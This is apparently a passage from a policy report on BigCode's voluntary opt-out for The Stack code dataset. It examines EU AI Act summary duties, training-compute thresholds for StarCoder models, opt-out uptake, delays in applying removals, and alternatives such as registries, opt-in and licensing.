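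More importantly, they graded documents and did not inspect training data. A provider could earn a high grade for explaining clearly how it handles reservations and still handle them badly. The same researchers wrote in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative "clearly meet the AI Act's bar". Their evidence therefore supported this claim for the summary but not for the copyright policy.

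As of March 2026, they had found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. By December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page, which continues the assessment, listed 80 summaries, including some from all three. Small and open projects still score highest. SmolLM3 still has a B+ for both transparency and usefulness, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+, respectively. The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it has found none. One is Apriel 1.5 15B Thinker from ServiceNow, BigCode's other leader, so experience with an open dataset has not led both companies to publish summaries consistently.

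The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission demanded information on copyright compliance as well as safety.

### Which BigCode models the duties cover

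Both duties apply only to providers of general-purpose AI models. Under the indicative criterion in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers commonly estimate the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the model.

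For StarCoderBase, from which BigCode made StarCoder, the calculation is 6 × 15.5 billion × 1 trillion, or 9.3 × 10²². The table shows the results of the same formula for SmolLM3 and the three StarCoder2 models, whose token counts come from Lozhkov and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Over 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase | 15.5 billion | 1 trillion | 9.3 × 10²² | No, by 7% |
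| StarCoder2-3B | 3 billion | 3.3 trillion | 5.9 × 10²² | No |
| StarCoder2-7B | 7 billion | 3.7 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | Yes |
| StarCoder2-15B | 15 billion | 4.3 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | Yes |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 2.0 × 10²³ | Yes |

StarCoderBase is too close to the threshold to classify with confidence. The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Based on the model's size and the roughly 8,000 tokens it could process at once, attention would add about 13%, putting the total just over the threshold. The two larger StarCoder2 models are well above it. The threshold is only indicative, though, and the guidelines allow a provider to show that a model above it is too narrow to be general-purpose. BigCode could try that argument for a model trained mainly on code.

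If the argument failed, the provider of those two models would have until August 2027 to publish a summary, because BigCode released them before the duties took effect. No StarCoder model appears in the AI Accountability Lab's lists of published and missing summaries. A link to The Stack v2 would not complete the form, because BigCode also trained StarCoder2 on GitHub issues, software documentation, scientific papers and Wikipedia.

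## Could a voluntary opt-out work for other developers?

BigCode's opt-out is voluntary on both sides, since BigCode chose to offer it and programmers can choose whether to request removal. EU copyright law gives only rightholders such a choice. Programmers need not reserve their rights, but a company that relies on the general TDM exception must respect any reservations they make.

Regulators could copy BigCode by encouraging developers to offer removal or by requiring them to. The case for encouragement depends on six premises:

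1. People can find out that a dataset includes their work.
2. Asking for removal is easy.
3. Developers carry out requests promptly.
4. Removal reaches copies and trained models.
5. The method works beyond code on one platform.
6. Developers will adopt it without compulsion.

If the law required removal, developers' willingness would matter less, but the other five premises would still have to hold.

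### Finding out

BigCode's lookup page works well for programmers who know about it. Hughes and colleagues mention posts on X, including one in December 2022 to publicise the tool, but no messages to individual repository owners. When BigCode processed the training data for StarCoder, 44 people had opted out. By 3 May 2023, users had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times. So few opt-outs could mean that most programmers did not mind or that most had never heard of the dataset.

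In BigCode's interviews and workshops, no interviewee wanted to opt out, which seems to support the first explanation. But the sessions cannot show how many programmers know about the tool, since the researchers were asking participants for their opinions of it. The 50 participants are also unlikely to be typical of GitHub users. They came mainly from North America and Europe, and the team found them through the Alan Turing Institute, The Turing Way and two public events, one of them a Mozilla Festival session on data rights.

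Even if the team had drawn 50 people at random and none had wanted to opt out, the true share who did could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Hughes and colleagues also do not say how many of the 50 they actually interviewed, and a smaller number would raise that limit. Their research is better evidence that people like having the choice than that few would use it.

BigCode also asked people who opted out during the first stage why they did so. Some raised the concerns about consent, payment, liability and privacy described earlier, and some thought their code was too poor to train a model on. Hughes and colleagues do not report how common each reason was.

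Other developers could build a lookup tool without publishing their data, as Jernite proposed in the 2023 memo. But a company that faces copyright claims has a reason not to build one, because the tool would help rightholders collect evidence against it.

### Asking for removal

The two-click request suits someone who owns a personal account but is harder for a group. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a participant put the NixOS request on the agenda of the project's steering committee, but said they were happy to have their own contributions used for training because models would get better at Nix. A single decision for the whole organisation would override either this participant's preference or the objector's.

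Opt-out requests are also public, since BigCode now receives them as GitHub issues that anyone can read. People who opt out because their files contain personal information may therefore draw attention to those files.

Even when opting out is easy, few people may do it. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) examined opt-outs from AI training on 3,445,751 websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. The sites came from lists of domains recorded by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Lawenda collected their robots.txt files and other signals in October 2026, then compared the files with web platforms' templates to see who had written each opt-out.

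Between 0.70% of sites (Germany) and 3.82% (the Czech Republic) opted out. Much of the difference came from platform defaults:

| Who has to act | Example | Share of the platform's sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| The owner, to allow training | IdoSell, a Polish shop platform | 95.2% |
| The owner, to change a preselected refusal | Shoptet, a Czech shop platform | 60–67% in its three main markets |
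| The owner, to switch on an opt-out | Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | 0.32–2.09% |
| The owner, to switch on an opt-out | Squarespace's AI setting | 0.19% |

These figures probably understate the overall opt-out rate, because Common Crawl's lists leave out many sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list. Lawenda did not ask owners why they left a setting unchanged. Some may not have noticed it, and others may want AI systems to find their pages.

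Owners must ask BigCode to exclude their code, so a small number of requests is weak evidence that programmers consent. GitHub could reach far more people by adding its own opt-out setting, particularly if it were on by default. But then most opt-outs would reflect GitHub's choice, and Lawenda notes that the law hasn't settled whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's decision.

### Waiting for the next version

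Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats* listed 1,664 issues in BigCode's request repository by February 2026. A user in the *Opt-out form* discussion counted more than 1,700 requests and complained that BigCode did not seem to have acted on the earliest, because the code was still there. Both figures count requests rather than people, and Ecosyste.ms may lag behind GitHub, but far more people seem to have asked to opt out since StarCoder, when the total was 44.

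BigCode has not necessarily ignored a request that is still open on GitHub, because requests take effect only in the next version of the dataset, whether or not anyone closes the issue. The complaint in *Legal issue(s)* supports this explanation, because its author reports that the lookup page showed their code as removed from v2.1. The author also objects that BigCode trained StarCoder2 on v2.0.1, which still contained the code, but v2.1 did not exist at the time.

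The delays are a stronger objection. BigCode planned to update the first generation of The Stack every three months, which would have meant 13 updates between the cut-off dates of February 2023 and July 2026, but it made only one. Old requests finally took effect in 2026, when BigCode applied them to v1.3 and Hugging Face applied them to The Stack v3 before its release.

Delays matter more for The Stack v3 because its full corpus contains files exactly as Hugging Face collected them. Hugging Face warns on the corpus's page that these files may include email addresses, passwords and other credentials. Developers can change their exposed credentials, but they have to wait for the next release to get their personal details removed.

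BigCode's maintainers do not appear to have answered the complaints. One complainant posted *Legal issue(s)* on both the dataset's page and a StarCoder model's page. Nobody replied on the model's page, and the only reply on the dataset's page came from a user who promised to leave the complainant's repository out of their own training data.

BigCode was a research project with the equivalent of six full-time employees and at least as much volunteer time, so a large company could probably update a dataset more often than BigCode did. BigCode had already automated the ownership check. Releasing new versions was the slow step, and regulators could set a deadline for it.

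### Copies and trained models

Removing code from a dataset does not affect models already trained on it. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* names Nvidia and JetBrains, which makes programming tools, among the companies that trained models on earlier versions of The Stack. One participant in the NixOS discussion saw little point in opting out, because commercial coding models had probably learned from the data already. The objector replied that a request would do no harm and might keep the code out of future models. That is reasonable only if the developers of those models use an updated version of the dataset.

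In *Considerations for opt-out compliance policies by AI model developers* (2024), a brief for the think tank Open Future, Paul Keller accepts that an opt-out can apply only to copies a developer makes after receiving it. Keller therefore asks developers to set each model's cut-off date as close as possible to the start of training and to publish that date. BigCode published a cut-off date for StarCoder2 and warned programmers in advance.

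Keller also wants developers to search their training data for other copies of an opted-out work. BigCode does not do this, but Hugging Face has made it more feasible. In the full corpus of The Stack v3, Hugging Face groups files that are at least 70% similar, based on the short sequences of code they share, and lists every repository that contains each distinct file. The company could use these records to trace copies of the files in a withdrawn repository.

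Hugging Face could not safely delete every match, however. Programmers often copy whole libraries into their projects, so a user could remove a popular library from the dataset just by having a copy of it. It would first have to establish who wrote each file, and the age of a repository is only a rough guide. A copy may also contain other people's changes, which they might want to keep in the dataset.

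### Beyond code on GitHub

Keller breaks an opt-out policy into four parts, which help to show how much of BigCode's procedure would transfer elsewhere:

| Part | What developers must settle | BigCode's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | How people specify a work | A repository under a GitHub username |
| Vocabulary | Which uses they refuse | Inclusion in The Stack, whatever the use |
| Infrastructure | Where they record the refusal | A GitHub issue addressed to BigCode |
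| Effect | What the developer then does | Leaves the repository out of later versions |

GitHub supplies both the identifier and a quick way to check who controls the account. Keller considers verifying rightholders so difficult that a first public registry would probably have to do without full checks. BigCode's approach could therefore suit other sites where people publish from their own accounts, such as art or video sites. It would not suit text that circulates on many websites with no account linking it to its author.

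A similar method has worked for images. Spawning let artists search the LAION-5B dataset for their works before adding them to its opt-out registry, which Hugging Face recommended in its 2024 guide. Stability AI, which makes image generators, promised to respect the registry. *Defining best practices for opting out of ML training*, an earlier Open Future brief (Keller and Warso, 2023), reports that the registry held 80 million opt-outs by March 2023, including 40,000 from individual creators.

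But the registry depended on one company, Spawning. The think tank Open Future reported in *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), its January response to a Commission consultation, that Spawning no longer seemed to maintain the registry and that its tools were no longer publicly available. A developer who had relied on the registry would have needed a new way to receive opt-outs.

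Open Future's two briefs propose a more durable system. In 2023, Keller and Warso asked the Commission to publish a list of free, documented ways to reserve rights, and hoped that an independent standard would later replace it. They warned against separate procedures for each AI company, as Hugging Face later did. In 2024, Keller also proposed a common vocabulary that would let people refuse generative AI training without refusing all text and data mining. Keller's other addition was public registries that any developer could check. The Commission or a non-profit funded by the parties could run a registry, or several organisations could link their own.

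Keller doubts that identifiers computed from a file's contents would work well for source code, because code changes so often. Opt-outs tied to web addresses might work better, including for people who do not control the whole site. One example would be a registry of GitHub repository addresses, which could use BigCode's ownership check. But it could not simply import BigCode's list, because the people on it asked to leave The Stack and may not object to other datasets.

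### Goodwill and legal pressure

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, defended The Stack in the *Opt-out form* discussion as a "great practical middle ground". Delangue argued that the dataset was large enough to train good models and more open and consensual than the usual practice of secretly collecting code. This is a fair defence of BigCode compared with companies that offer no removal, but it gives those companies no reason to start offering it.

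In 2023, Keller and Warso found that most major developers had made no clear commitment to respect opt-outs. Stability AI and Hugging Face were the main exceptions, and OpenAI had said that its crawler would follow robots.txt. For *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (2026), Drabczyk and Tarkowski conducted eight in-depth interviews at seven European initiatives. Six of the initiatives were building language models and one was collecting publications on climate change.

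Some of these projects did more than they thought the law required. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium building models for European languages, believed it could rely on the research exception, under which rightholders cannot opt out. It still tried to exclude opted-out material, and removed domains from older web data if their robots.txt files disallowed crawling. The climate project also respected opt-outs that it did not think it had to follow.

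Their reasons were partly self-interested. The climate project wanted to protect its reputation and feared that someone might later decide the research exception did not cover it. Other research institutions followed the stricter general exception because companies would be able to use their models. The researchers also chose these initiatives for their work on open-source AI, so their choices provide little evidence of how a closed commercial developer would behave without legal pressure.

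Respecting opt-outs voluntarily also costs money. One interviewee said that filtering out works with plain-language opt-outs would take a significant part of the project's computing budget. Interviewees asked for a precise standard and legal protection for developers who follow it in good faith. Such protection would reward developers for respecting opt-outs without requiring each one to build a procedure like BigCode's.

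### Asking first, or paying

Some programmers object to any opt-out, however well it works. One developer in the *Opt-out form* discussion called Delangue's comparison with secret collection a "false dichotomy", because BigCode could have asked for permission. Delangue welcomed the idea of an opt-in dataset and asked whether anyone could lead the work.

Another participant in that discussion thought that the Apache 2.0 licence gave consent for copyright purposes but not informed consent to training, and suggested new licences that would let programmers express a choice. By contrast, a participant in the NixOS discussion argued that the MIT licence already permits any use, and that people who dislike some uses should say so when they choose a licence.

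Opt-in would stop developers from treating silence as agreement, but it might produce a very small dataset. If programmers had opted in as rarely as website owners opted out in Lawenda's study, BigCode would have lost nearly all its data. The dataset would have excluded programmers who would have agreed if asked, along with those who objected.

Legal scholars have doubts about the EU's opt-out too. Lawenda cites Nicola Lucchi, whose 2025 study for the European Parliament noted the lack of a harmonised standard for valid reservations, and João Pedro Quintais, who criticised a court's suggestion that a reservation in plain language might be enough. Keller and Warso, who support the EU's approach, called it "largely ineffective" in 2023 because creators did not know which signals developers would respect. BigCode avoids this uncertainty by telling programmers where to send a request, but only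 for its own dataset.

Some organisations that represent creators see opting out mainly as a way to get paid. Keller and Warso report that these groups want to combine opt-outs with collective licensing, so that developers could use reserved works for a fee. The European Writers' Council does not accept that the TDM exceptions govern AI training at all. Creators could negotiate voluntary licences under current law, but Keller and Warso consider a compulsory levy incompatible with it.

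GPT-NL, a Dutch language model in Drabczyk and Tarkowski's study, shows that a developer can pay for data. Its developers trained it on public-domain and licensed texts and agreed terms collectively with a group of data providers. The providers receive a share of revenue based on how much data they contributed and how much of it the developers used. To fund further work, the developers charge for commercial use and do not release the model as open source. Paying the owners of millions of small repositories would be much harder than negotiating with a group of organisations.

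The French company Pleias avoids negotiations by training only on openly licensed or public-domain material. It accepts that its models may be less capable than proprietary ones. Its approach would not satisfy the programmers who object to BigCode's use of permissively licensed code, because Pleias also relies on open licences.

COMMUNIA is one of the organisations behind Drabczyk and Tarkowski's study. The study recommends confirming in law that research organisations can train models under the research exception and release them openly, even for commercial use. It also calls for a European public training corpus and a right to share datasets for research. Under these proposals, research projects would not have to honour opt-outs for the texts they use. For the same to apply to source code, lawmakers would also have to extend the research exception to computer programs.
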